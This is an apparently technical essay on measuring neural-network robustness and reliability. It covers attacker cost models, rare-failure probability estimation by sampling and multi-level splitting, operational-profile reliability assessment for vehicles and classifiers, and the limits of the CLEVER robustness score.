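Dalvi and colleagues offer a more useful version of the question by including the attacker's costs. Let W(x, x′) be the cost of turning a spam message x into x′, and let ΔU be what the spammer gains if the filter lets it through. The spammer looks for the cheapest x′ that passes the filter and uses it only if

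W(x, x′) < ΔU.

Minimum distortion can also be measured by what a change costs the attacker. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from a delivered message will not spend a cent disguising it, even if the disguise would work. This measure requires an estimate of the attacker's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues assume both sides know these amounts.

The difficulty of an attack also affects how useful a norm-bounded figure is. If an attacker can make small pixel changes, one adversarial example within the bound refutes a claim of security. A certificate for the same bound rules out only attacks within it, and the attacker will use the easiest one left. Certifying a stop-sign classifier against changes of 0.03 per pixel therefore adds little security while anyone can knock over the sign. It adds more where the defender has already made crude attacks difficult, for example by having people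 inspect the inputs.

### Rare accidents in heavy use

A system can also do a lot of harm without an attacker. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each classify 100 stop signs a day makes 10 million classifications a day. If one in a million fails by chance, the fleet has ten failures a day. At one in a billion, it has one failure every 100 days. Worst-case robustness is the same at both rates, since errors exist either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to put the cars on the road.

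This is the strongest argument for PR, and Webb and colleagues make it with a similar example. A network that recognises objects in a car's path will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, and even if it were, it would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe to deploy, and a probability helps with that decision.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that worst-case robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy and require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. It proves that, for some classes of problems, a model can achieve probabilistic robustness with no more data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy.

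Probabilistic certificates can also cover a larger radius. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) considered random noise from sources such as rounding, image preprocessing and the environment. By accepting a 0.01% chance of error, they could certify a radius up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case one on small networks, and up to 32.8% larger on large networks. This gain is real for random noise but doesn't help against an attacker, who will look for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

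Many systems face both accidents and attacks. Goodfellow suggests choosing between models by the share a of inputs that will be adversarial:

expected accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy on unchanged inputs + a × robust accuracy.

By the previous section's figures, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 beats the standard one only if attackers supply more than about 19% of the inputs. In Goodfellow's example, which uses larger images and different networks, the threshold is 7.1%.

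The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although an error that an attacker chooses may do far more damage than a random one. It also assumes that the measured robust accuracy is correct, when a stronger attack could lower it. And it assumes that a, the share of adversarial inputs, is the same for both models. Goodfellow warns that the more vulnerable model may attract more attacks, in which case a depends on the classifier, as the adversarial inputs themselves do.

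## How is a very small probability of misclassification estimated?

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to apply n independent random changes to an input and divide the number that cause an error by n. This works well when errors are common, but when the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion, most testers will see no errors and their estimate will be zero.

### What error-free trials establish

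A run of trials without an error still limits how large the failure probability p can be. The chance of n error-free trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the misclassification probability p is about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million at this confidence level therefore takes about three million error-free trials, or 4.7 million if one error is allowed.

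The result is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that testers who follow the procedure will state a false bound at most 5% of the time. The procedure requires the trials to be independent draws from the stated noise distribution, but it makes no assumptions about the network.

If none of PRBench's 100 random changes to an image causes an error, the upper bound on that image's probability of error is 3%. A hundred changes per image are enough to estimate an average over thousands of images, but too few to distinguish an image that fails once in 1,000 changes from one that fails once in a billion.

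*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.003 seconds per sample on large image networks. At that speed, running three million trials per input takes two and a half hours for one photograph and more than 100 days for 1,000. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, up to 50 of the 1,000 bounds could be expected to be false. For all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, each photograph would need about 9.9 million trials.

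Estimating the probability of misclassification, p, is harder than bounding it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of an estimate from n trials as (1 − p)/(pn), so the number of trials must grow as 1/p to keep the relative variance fixed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10^−r with a relative error of 10% requires 10^(r+2) samples, which is ten billion for a probability of 10^−8.

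### Testing against a threshold

Often the tester only needs to know whether p is at most some threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues built a tool for this, PROVERO. The user sets a tolerance η and an error rate δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ.

A direct method estimates p to within η/2 and compares the estimate with θ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes 55 million samples. PROVERO first runs tests that need few samples but can only detect a p far from θ, and narrows the interval if they are inconclusive. If p is 0.3, it returns "no" after 4,246 samples.

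PROVERO's answers hold only at a stated confidence and within a tolerance. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the threshold θ was 0.0001 but the tolerance η was 0.001, so a "yes" ruled out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, at 99% confidence. The tool used about 80,000 samples per image. If no sample fails, the elementary calculation rules out the same probabilities after about 4,200 samples, but as it stands it doesn't cover images on which a few samples fail. The number of samples PROVERO needs still grows with 1/p, so a threshold of one in a million would take millions of samples.

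### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues reduced the cost by breaking one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. They needed a score that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error:

s(x) = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label.

An error occurs when s reaches zero. If we choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, then

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

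Each factor can be around one tenth, which takes few samples to estimate. The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N random changes from the noise distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set the level at the score that the top tenth of the samples reach. If that score is above zero, set the level to zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p by the share of samples at or above the level, usually 0.1.
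4. Discard the samples below the level, and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
5. Give each copy M small random moves. Under uniform noise, accept a move if the sample stays inside the perturbation set and at or above the level, and otherwise leave the sample where it was.
6. Return to step 2 with the moved samples. Stop when the level reaches zero, or when the running estimate falls below a chosen cutoff, in which case report zero.

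The moves in step 5 are Metropolis–Hastings steps, which spread the duplicates out again so that the samples come to represent all the changes that reach the current level. When the noise is not uniform, the acceptance rule also depends on how likely the new change is. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 23%.

Splitting by tenths takes eight levels to reach a probability of 10^−8. The first level needs N evaluations of the network, and each of the other seven needs N × M. With Webb and colleagues' settings of N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, that makes about 70 million evaluations. Their algorithm also moves the samples once more at the end to collect varied examples of failures, which brings the total to about 80 million.

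| Failure probability | Plain sampling, 95% bound with no errors | Plain sampling, estimate to about 10% | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 30,000 | 1 million | 30 million |
| 10^−6 | 3 million | 100 million | 50 million |
| 10^−8 | 300 million | 10 billion | 70 million |
| 10^−12 | 3 trillion | 100 trillion | 110 million |

At these settings, splitting wastes effort when errors are common but saves a lot of it when they are rare. If the moves worked perfectly, the relative error of splitting would be between 6% and 10% in every row.

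### How well has splitting been tested?

Webb and colleagues' main test used the small collision-prediction network. Splitting found a violation of all 172 properties that can be violated, while plain sampling missed eight. Plain sampling drew 10^10 inputs per property, so by the rule of three, each of those eight probably has a violation probability below 3 × 10^−10.

Both methods also returned zero for the other 328 properties, which cannot be violated. This is weak evidence, because neither method can report a violation without finding one.

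The estimates agreed closely with plain sampling for probabilities above about 3 × 10^−7, where plain sampling is accurate. For rarer violations, there was no reference value to compare them with, because the verifier shows that a violation exists but not how probable it is. Thirty repeated runs gave nearly identical results, but they could all share the same bias.

Webb and colleagues also ran splitting on an image network with about two million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling took an hour to draw five million samples. The estimates from the two methods agreed, but five million samples are too few to check an estimate much below one in a million.

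A nonzero estimate from splitting proves that errors exist, but Baluta and colleagues object that the estimate comes with no stated confidence. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) partly addresses this by turning splitting into a test of whether p is below a critical level and deriving guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

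### Bounds without sampling

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, needs no random trials. It starts from a worst-case verifier, which finds a linear function that never exceeds the margin between the correct label and one wrong label anywhere in the perturbation set. Let μ be the value of this function at the unchanged image and A its list of coefficients, one per pixel. Random changes to different pixels partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often they add up to more than μ:

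Pr[the wrong label overtakes the correct one] ≤ exp(−μ² / (2γ²‖A‖²)), if μ > 0,

where γ is the largest permitted change to a pixel and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This is a proof, provided that the changes to different pixels are independent and symmetric around zero. Weng and colleagues describe their results as having "99.99% confidence", but the 99.99% is a share of the random noise and not the reliability of a statistical test. It also covers one wrong label at a time. With ten labels, one has to add up nine failure probabilities.

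The advantage is that estimating the probability of a rare failure takes no more computation than estimating that of a common one. Going from a probability of 10^−4 to 10^−8 requires a margin 1.41 times as large relative to γ‖A‖.

The weakness is the linear function, which has to stay below the margin across the whole perturbation set and becomes looser as the set grows. On one small digit-recognition network, the worst-case certificate reached a radius of 0.0275, and PROVEN reached 0.0491 with a guarantee of 99.99%. Lowering the guarantee to 5% raised the radius by only 8%, to 0.0531, so the linear function limits the result, rather than the randomness of the noise.

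Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, avoid this step. They draw N samples and certify the radius if none of them fails, where

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

ε is the permitted failure probability and δ the chance of a false certificate. This is the rule of three with a larger constant: for one in a million at 95% confidence, it asks for eight million samples instead of three. On digit networks with ReLU units, the radii were roughly seven to 44 times as large as PROVEN's for the same failure probability. On purely linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear function is exact, most of the difference disappeared.

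Anderson and Sojoudi's result, unlike the other, is a confidence bound, and the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε, where ε is the failure probability. With δ at 10^−5, a failure probability of 0.001 takes 25,000 samples, and one in a billion would take 25 billion. Their search also repeats the test at several radii, which increases the overall chance of a false certificate, but this matters little when δ is so small.

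PROVEN's results for Gaussian noise are less reliable because the noise has no upper limit, while the linear function is valid only inside the perturbation set. Weng and colleagues keep the standard deviation low enough that 99.7% of the noise falls inside the set, but that figure holds for a single pixel. If each of 784 independent pixel values has a 99.73% probability of staying within three standard deviations, the probability that all of them do is only about 12%. The Gaussian results are therefore approximations, as Weng and colleagues indicate in their formulas.

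*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities to bound the probability that a language model classifies a noisy example correctly.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) presents a method that needs much less computation. Its motivating application is aviation, where US guidance limits the most serious failures to 10^−9 per operating hour. The method generates about 1,000 noisy copies of an image and, for each one, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. It then fits a normal curve to these values and uses it to estimate the probability that a new value will exceed a threshold, such as 60%.

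RoMA assumes that the values are normally distributed, but this was true for only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the others, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every value to a power chosen to make the distribution closer to normal, and tests for normality again. If the transformed values also fail the test, RoMA returns no estimate. This happened for 18% of the queries in one experiment and about 10% in another.

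The normality test does not guarantee that the scores are sound, although Levy and Katz believe it does, because a thousand samples contain almost no information about events with a probability of one in a million. Suppose one noisy copy in 100,000 causes a confident error unrelated to the rest of the distribution. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time. The scores would then pass the test, and the fitted curve might give a probability of 10^−9. By the rule of three, 1,000 error-free samples support an upper bound of 0.3%. Any smaller figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so RoMA gives an estimate rather than a bound.

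Civil engineers face the same problem. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) fitted a lognormal curve to 1,000 simulations of a slope that rarely collapses. The curve gave a failure probability 2.7 times the estimate from a method that sampled the failures directly. This error was on the safe side, but a fitted curve could also underestimate the probability of failure.

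RoMA's score also differs from PR because it ignores errors made with a confidence below the threshold. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator in such cases. The score can therefore be much higher than PR. In their worked example, the wrong-label confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and the score is 95.91%. The model always predicts a label that has more than half of the confidence, and under the same normal curve, a wrong label has more than half on 49% of noisy copies. The PR of that image is therefore at most 51%.

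### Missed regions

Splitting can give a wrong estimate if the samples fail to spread out, which statisticians call poor mixing. Suppose the errors around a photograph lie in two separate regions, and the score rises steadily towards the first but stays low until very close to the second. The early levels then eliminate every sample near the second region, and small moves cannot cross the gap later. The estimate covers only the first region and is too low.

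Making more moves at each level improves the estimate. Webb and colleagues found that 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy on images of digits, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more. They also found that keeping more than a tenth of the samples at each level introduced bias. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that using too few samples per level can make such estimates substantially inaccurate.

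The main alternative is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution q that makes failures more likely and corrects for this by weighting each failure by p(δ)/q(δ). Webb and colleagues rejected it because it scales poorly to inputs with many dimensions. Recent work on reliability, such as *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), tries to find a better q with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that generate samples and can also compute their probability density. For image classifiers, Zhao describes a 2023 estimator that uses gradients to guide its moves as highly efficient.

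These methods can also miss failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a problem with only two dimensions and three failure regions, in which an existing sampler missed the third region and returned a biased estimate. An image has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance how many failure regions surround it.

### Zeros that are not zero

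Splitting would never stop if no errors existed, so it needs the cutoff in step 6. In one experiment with digits, Webb and colleagues set it at exp(−250), or about 10^−109. An error this unlikely has no practical importance under random noise, but an attacker may still be able to cause it. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and all 784 pixels of a digit influence the margin equally. If uniform noise causes an error with probability exp(−250), the margin is at most 22 times the standard deviation of the noise's effect on it. An attacker who moves every pixel as far as permitted in the harmful direction reduces the margin by 48 standard deviations, so less than half of the permitted change is enough to cause an error.

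Webb and colleagues accordingly treat the share of images at the cutoff as an upper bound on the share that are truly robust.

The probability can also be exactly zero even when errors exist. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples may lie on a set of measure zero, meaning a set that the noise has no chance of hitting. This is less common than it sounds, because a network's scores usually change continuously with the input. Inputs close to a clear error are then also errors, and uniform noise has some tiny probability of hitting them. But the problem can arise if software in front of the network treats a pixel value of exactly 0 as missing data and this causes an error. Continuous noise will never produce an exact 0, but a camera with a dead pixel will produce one in every photograph. No estimator can correct for this, because the probability of error under the noise distribution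 it was given is in fact zero.

### A noise distribution that nobody has justified

Webb and colleagues' definition, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses, leaves the choice of noise distribution to the user. When failures are rare, a small mistake in that choice has a large effect on the estimated probability. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, a failure probability of 10^−8 puts the boundary 5.6 standard deviations from the input. If the real noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, the failure probability is 17 times as high. A tester could run billions of evaluations to reduce the sampling error to 10% and still be wrong by a factor of 17.

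In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that uniform and Gaussian noise are usually just illustrations, and that evidence for the right distribution is often impossible to get. They propose searching a family of distributions for the one that gives the lowest probabilistic robustness (PR). Their program trains a mixture of Gaussian distributions to cause as many errors as possible within the perturbation set, then measures PR on test images with noise from that mixture.

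For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, probabilistic robustness (PR) was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 76.29% under the learned distribution. The failure rate under the learned distribution was therefore more than eight times the rate under uniform noise. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to zero.

The result depends on which distributions the search may consider. Wang and colleagues prove that if the search may consider every distribution, the lowest probabilistic robustness equals worst-case robustness, because a distribution can put all its weight on one adversarial example. Someone therefore still has to justify the choice of distributions.

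The search may also miss the minimum. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image should do at least as much damage as noise that cannot. In one comparison, however, PR was higher with adaptive noise (84.17%) than with noise that did not depend on the image (73.25%), so the training had evidently not found the most harmful adaptive distribution. Wang and colleagues want to know how robust a model is "at least", but a search that can miss the minimum PR gives only an upper limit on it.

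## When does a probability of misclassification support a reliability claim?

The methods in the previous section estimate the chance of an error near one photograph. A reliability claim covers all the inputs a system receives in use, so it also depends on how often each kind occurs.

Zhao explains that engineers measure reliability differently for different systems. Flight control software runs continuously, so they count its failures per hour. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system acts only on request, so they use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

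Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt this measure to classifiers. They define the probability of misclassification per random input as

λ = ∫ 1[ f errs on x ] Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of the next input in use. Without a profile λ has no value, and two users of the same classifier can have very different values of λ.

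### An example with three cells

To calculate λ, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small regions called cells and replace the integral with a sum:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i and λᵢ is the misclassification rate there. In practice there are a great many cells, each covering only slight variations of an image, but three broad ones are enough to show the arithmetic. The figures below are invented.

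| Cell | Share of use | Misclassification rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Low sun behind the sign | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00068 |

The classifier mislabels about seven stop signs in 10,000, and low sun causes 74% of the errors. On a road where the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, λ is 0.0054, eight times as high. Weighting the cells equally instead of by the profile would give 0.017.

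Both the shares and the rates are estimates. Dong and colleagues combine their uncertainties with

Var(λ) = Σ [ λᵢ² Var(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² Var(λᵢ) + Var(Opᵢ) Var(λᵢ) ].

If the shares come from a log of 1,000 photographs and each rate comes from 100,000 random trials, the standard deviation of λ is 0.00016. About 96% of the variance comes from the share of low-sun photographs, because the log contains only ten of them. Running more trials would barely reduce the standard deviation, but logging 10,000 photographs would reduce it to 0.00006.

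Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives a 97.5% upper bound just under 0.001, so the classifier would narrowly meet a requirement of one error in 1,000. But this calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for a count of ten. An exact binomial limit on the low-sun share raises the bound to about 0.0011, so the classifier does not meet the requirement.

The formula also assumes that all the estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The shares cannot be independent because they have to add up to 1, although their dependence changes the variance by only about 1% here.

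### The assessment model step by step

The full model has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use from recorded inputs. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump of probability on each recorded input and adding up the bumps.
3. Estimate each cell's misclassification rate by random sampling or multi-level splitting. A cell with labelled data takes its label from the data. An empty cell takes the label that the classifier itself predicts most often. A cell with conflicting labels gets a rate of 1.
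4. Combine the estimates and their variances, and calculate an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the steps on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate λ at 0.0049, but the classifier's test error is 0.018. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is also a direct estimate of λ, and it is nearly four times as high. A likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which counts the wrong label as correct and records no errors when a classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell. The gap was almost tenfold on a dataset with sparse data and much smaller on one with dense data, which fits this explanation.

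The upper bound in this demonstration is also doubtful. Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% bound of 0.004899, but their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 for that variance. The printed bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Images have too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate copy. They estimate the profile from the compressed images, draw some images at random, measure the misclassification rate around each one, and average the rates, weighted by the profile. For handwritten digits, λ was 0.047% with standard training and 0.018% with adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, it was 31.5% and 9.7%.

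The weighting probably distorts these estimates. If the dataset follows the profile, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, so a random draw reflects the profile without weights. Weighting the drawn images then counts the profile twice. In the three-cell example, this would lower λ from 0.00068 to 0.000115. It could also explain why the estimate for the standard digit classifier is only a fiftieth of its 2.35% test error.

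### Two vehicles and an assurance case

Dong and colleagues applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its object detector recognises six kinds of object, including a gas tank and the vehicle's docking cage. They reviewed what could go wrong and built a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. In one branch, a misclassified object leads the vehicle too close to the equipment. With a complete tree, engineers can work back from a tolerable accident rate to the highest acceptable λ. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but such data are scarce, so they set no target for λ.

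The assessment compressed images of 196,608 pixel values into eight numbers and used random changes of up to 0.06 per pixel. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability, but the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images.

The ground vehicle was a physical robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced accuracy much more here. Mean average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make a system less reliable even if it becomes more robust, because λ includes errors on unaltered images. They report λ for both vehicles only in graphs.

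They made a more direct check on a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, where they could compare the model's estimate with one from 100,000 plain random samples, and the two agreed.

Dong and colleagues also provide templates for using λ in an assurance case. The main claim is that λ is below a required bound with a stated confidence. Each of the model's four steps has its own supporting argument, and each assumption becomes a side-claim that needs evidence. The templates count only the first image in which an object becomes visible, because successive video frames are not independent. They do not develop the arguments about security or about the detector's ability to locate objects, track them and respond in time.

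### What has to hold

The random changes must resemble the disturbances that occur in use. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell, and they accept that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) recommends a distribution that covers every disturbance of concern, even if it does not model them accurately. That is sensible advice for training, but a reliability claim needs the actual frequencies of the disturbances because λ is itself a frequency.

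Each changed input also needs a correct label, since a classifier that labels every image "dog" is stable but useless. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that images with different true labels are usually well separated. They estimate the separation from the closest differently labelled images in the dataset, so more data can lower the estimate but not raise it. For CIFAR-10, they estimate a limit of 0.106 and use a radius of 0.1, which leaves little room for error.

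The radius needs its own justification. The separation between labels limits how large the radius can be, but it doesn't establish how large disturbances are in service. In Wang, Webb and Rainforth's experiments, increasing the radius of uniform noise from 0.157 to 0.5 on their rescaled pixel values raised an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's error rate on test images from 10.6% to 42.4%. Neither figure is a failure rate in service unless the camera produces that much noise.

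Finally, the profile has to stay stable. Developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of training image, so a training set may not represent use at all. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that testing with the wrong profile can bias the estimate. Even a correct profile can become outdated. If the share of low-sun photographs rises from 1% to 3% in winter and the share of clear ones falls to match, λ rises to 0.0017, two and a half times its earlier value, even though the classifier has not changed.

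Keeping the cells separate makes such a shift easier to handle, because engineers can apply new shares to the old rates without repeating the tests. *CUBICS* (2026) takes this approach with eight situations defined by rain, wind and time of day, estimating a failure probability for each and comparing it with outcomes during operation. The approach still requires the failure rate within each situation to stay roughly constant. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, addresses uncertainty about the shares. When the usage log is short, it uses an uncertain profile instead of a single prior belief about use.

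Some systems may have no usable operational profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that AI agents can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution to average their failures over.

### Global probabilistic robustness

Several measures average probabilistic robustness over all inputs without dividing them into cells. Wang, Webb and Rainforth define total statistical robustness as the error rate when both the input and the change to it are random. They found that one random change per image is often enough for a good estimate, because a few fragile inputs cause most of the errors and the inaccuracies for individual images average out. Estimating an error rate of 0.00068 to within about 10% would take about 147,000 randomly chosen photographs, with one change each.

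Mu and Lim measure the same thing from the other side, as the probability of a correct answer, and call it tower robustness. They put bounds on it in two stages. For each test image, a binomial test checks whether at most a share κ of random changes cause errors, with an error rate of at most α. If q is the share of images that pass, then

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α).

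The derivation contains a sign error, and the denominator on the left should be 1 − α. The published lower bound is therefore valid but lower than necessary. Both bounds treat q as known, although testers must estimate it from a finite test set.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. A method that concentrates on the worst of its random samples had the highest lower bound on tower robustness, over 90.6%, while PGD adversarial training reached just over 80%. PRBench had ranked adversarial training higher on mean PR, but mean PR leaves out images that the model mislabels before any change, and tower robustness counts them. The published formula also cannot exceed 73.6% at Mu and Lim's default of κ = α = 0.1, so the 90.6% must come from stricter settings.

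These bounds are too wide for many reliability claims. In the three-cell example, if κ is 0.01 and the binomial test never errs, photographs taken in clear daylight or rain pass, so q is 0.99. The bounds then put the failure probability between 0.01% and 2%, a 200-fold range, when the true value is 0.068%. Reducing κ cannot bring the upper limit below 1%, because the calculation allows for every low-sun photograph failing every time.

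Mu and Lim also show that tower robustness equals ordinary accuracy on the data distribution with noise added. If the photographs come from actual use, they already contain camera noise and rain, so adding more noise gives the failure rate for conditions worse than those the system operates in.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilistic programs to describe which inputs are meaningful, and multi-level splitting to find rare failures among them. A reliability claim also requires evidence that the program describes the inputs the system will receive.

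### Why the operating record does not cover an attacker

Suppose the stop-sign classifier has processed a million independent photographs in use and mislabelled 680 of them. We can infer with 95% confidence that λ is between 0.00063 and 0.00073. This inference holds only for inputs that follow the same profile, and an attacker can change the profile.

| Who chooses the input | Probability of an error |
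|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary use) | 0.00068 |
| An attacker who can choose the cell | 0.05 |
| An attacker who can also choose the change within the cell | 1 |

An attacker who can only choose when the car meets the sign will wait for low sun, which raises the error rate 74-fold. The error rate is then the largest λᵢ instead of the average weighted by shares of use. An attacker who can also search for a harmful change within a cell can cause an error every time in any of the three cells, because each has an error rate above zero and therefore contains errors to find.

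An attacker who controls a small share of inputs can greatly increase the error rate. If 1% of photographs come from an attacker who can cause an error every time, the overall error rate is 1.07%, 16 times the rate in the operating record.

Reliability and security also call for different repairs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that rarely occur in use, and should look for the likely ones. That is right for reliability, since λ falls by 73% if engineers reduce the error rate in low sun to 0.0001. But an attacker who can choose only the cell will then wait for rain, where the error rate is 0.001, and one who can search within a cell will still succeed every time.

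## Why is an estimated robustness score not a guarantee?

Attacks give only an upper bound on minimum distortion. Verifiers give a lower bound, but early ones were too slow for large networks. A robustness score estimates the lower bound from samples or gradients without proving it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it as a metric, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still covers it.

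CLEVER starts from a correct theorem but replaces one quantity in it with an estimate, and an underestimate can make the score too high.

### From a gradient to a safe distance

Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of one wrong label. The wrong label wins once g falls below zero. Let L be the largest size of the gradient of g anywhere within distance R of the image x₀. The margin can then fall by at most L for each unit of distance:

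g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

The margin therefore stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below

safe distance = min( g(x₀)/L, R ).

We cap the distance at R because L applies only within that neighbourhood. If we measure changes by Euclidean length, we measure the gradient the same way. If we measure them by the largest change to one pixel, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its components. We repeat the calculation for each wrong label and keep the smallest distance.

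A computer can quickly find the gradient at one point, but L is a maximum over infinitely many points in thousands of dimensions. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around the image, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
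4. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at R.

The third step uses extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of large batches can converge to only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues tested whether their maxima fitted one of these, the reverse Weibull family. In every setting, the test did not reject the fit for at least 93% of images.

But a good fit to the sampled gradients is weak evidence about those the sample missed, as with the fitted curves in RoMA. If the steepest region fills a billionth of the ball, 512,000 samples will miss it 99.95% of the time. That region still determines L, because L is a maximum.

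*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that an incomplete sample cannot give an upper bound on a quantity like L, only a lower confidence bound. CLEVER divides by L to estimate the safe distance, so a lower bound on L gives an upper bound on that distance, but a guarantee needs a lower bound.

The samples also lie far from the image. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, only 2^−3,072 of the volume, or about 10^−925, is within half the radius of the centre. With R set to 5, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments, practically every sample is almost 5 away from the image. A score of 0.1 therefore depends on gradients measured at about 50 times the distance it describes.

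### When the true gradient is ten times larger

Suppose the margin for a stop-sign photograph is 2 and CLEVER estimates the largest gradient at 4. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the true largest gradient is 40, the theorem guarantees only 2/40 = 0.05.

The nearest adversarial example could be at any distance beyond 0.05. Suppose that in some direction the margin falls at a rate of 4 for the first 0.1, from 2 to 1.6, and then at a rate of 40. It reaches zero after another 0.04, so the minimum distortion is at most 0.14. The score of 0.5 is at least 3.5 times the minimum distortion because the samples missed a steep stretch only 0.04 long.

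*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares CLEVER's estimates with the true value of L on networks small enough for L to be calculated. One group of networks distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and the other uses synthetic data.

| Method | What it gives | Error in L, digits | Error in L, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient in a random sample | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
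| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |

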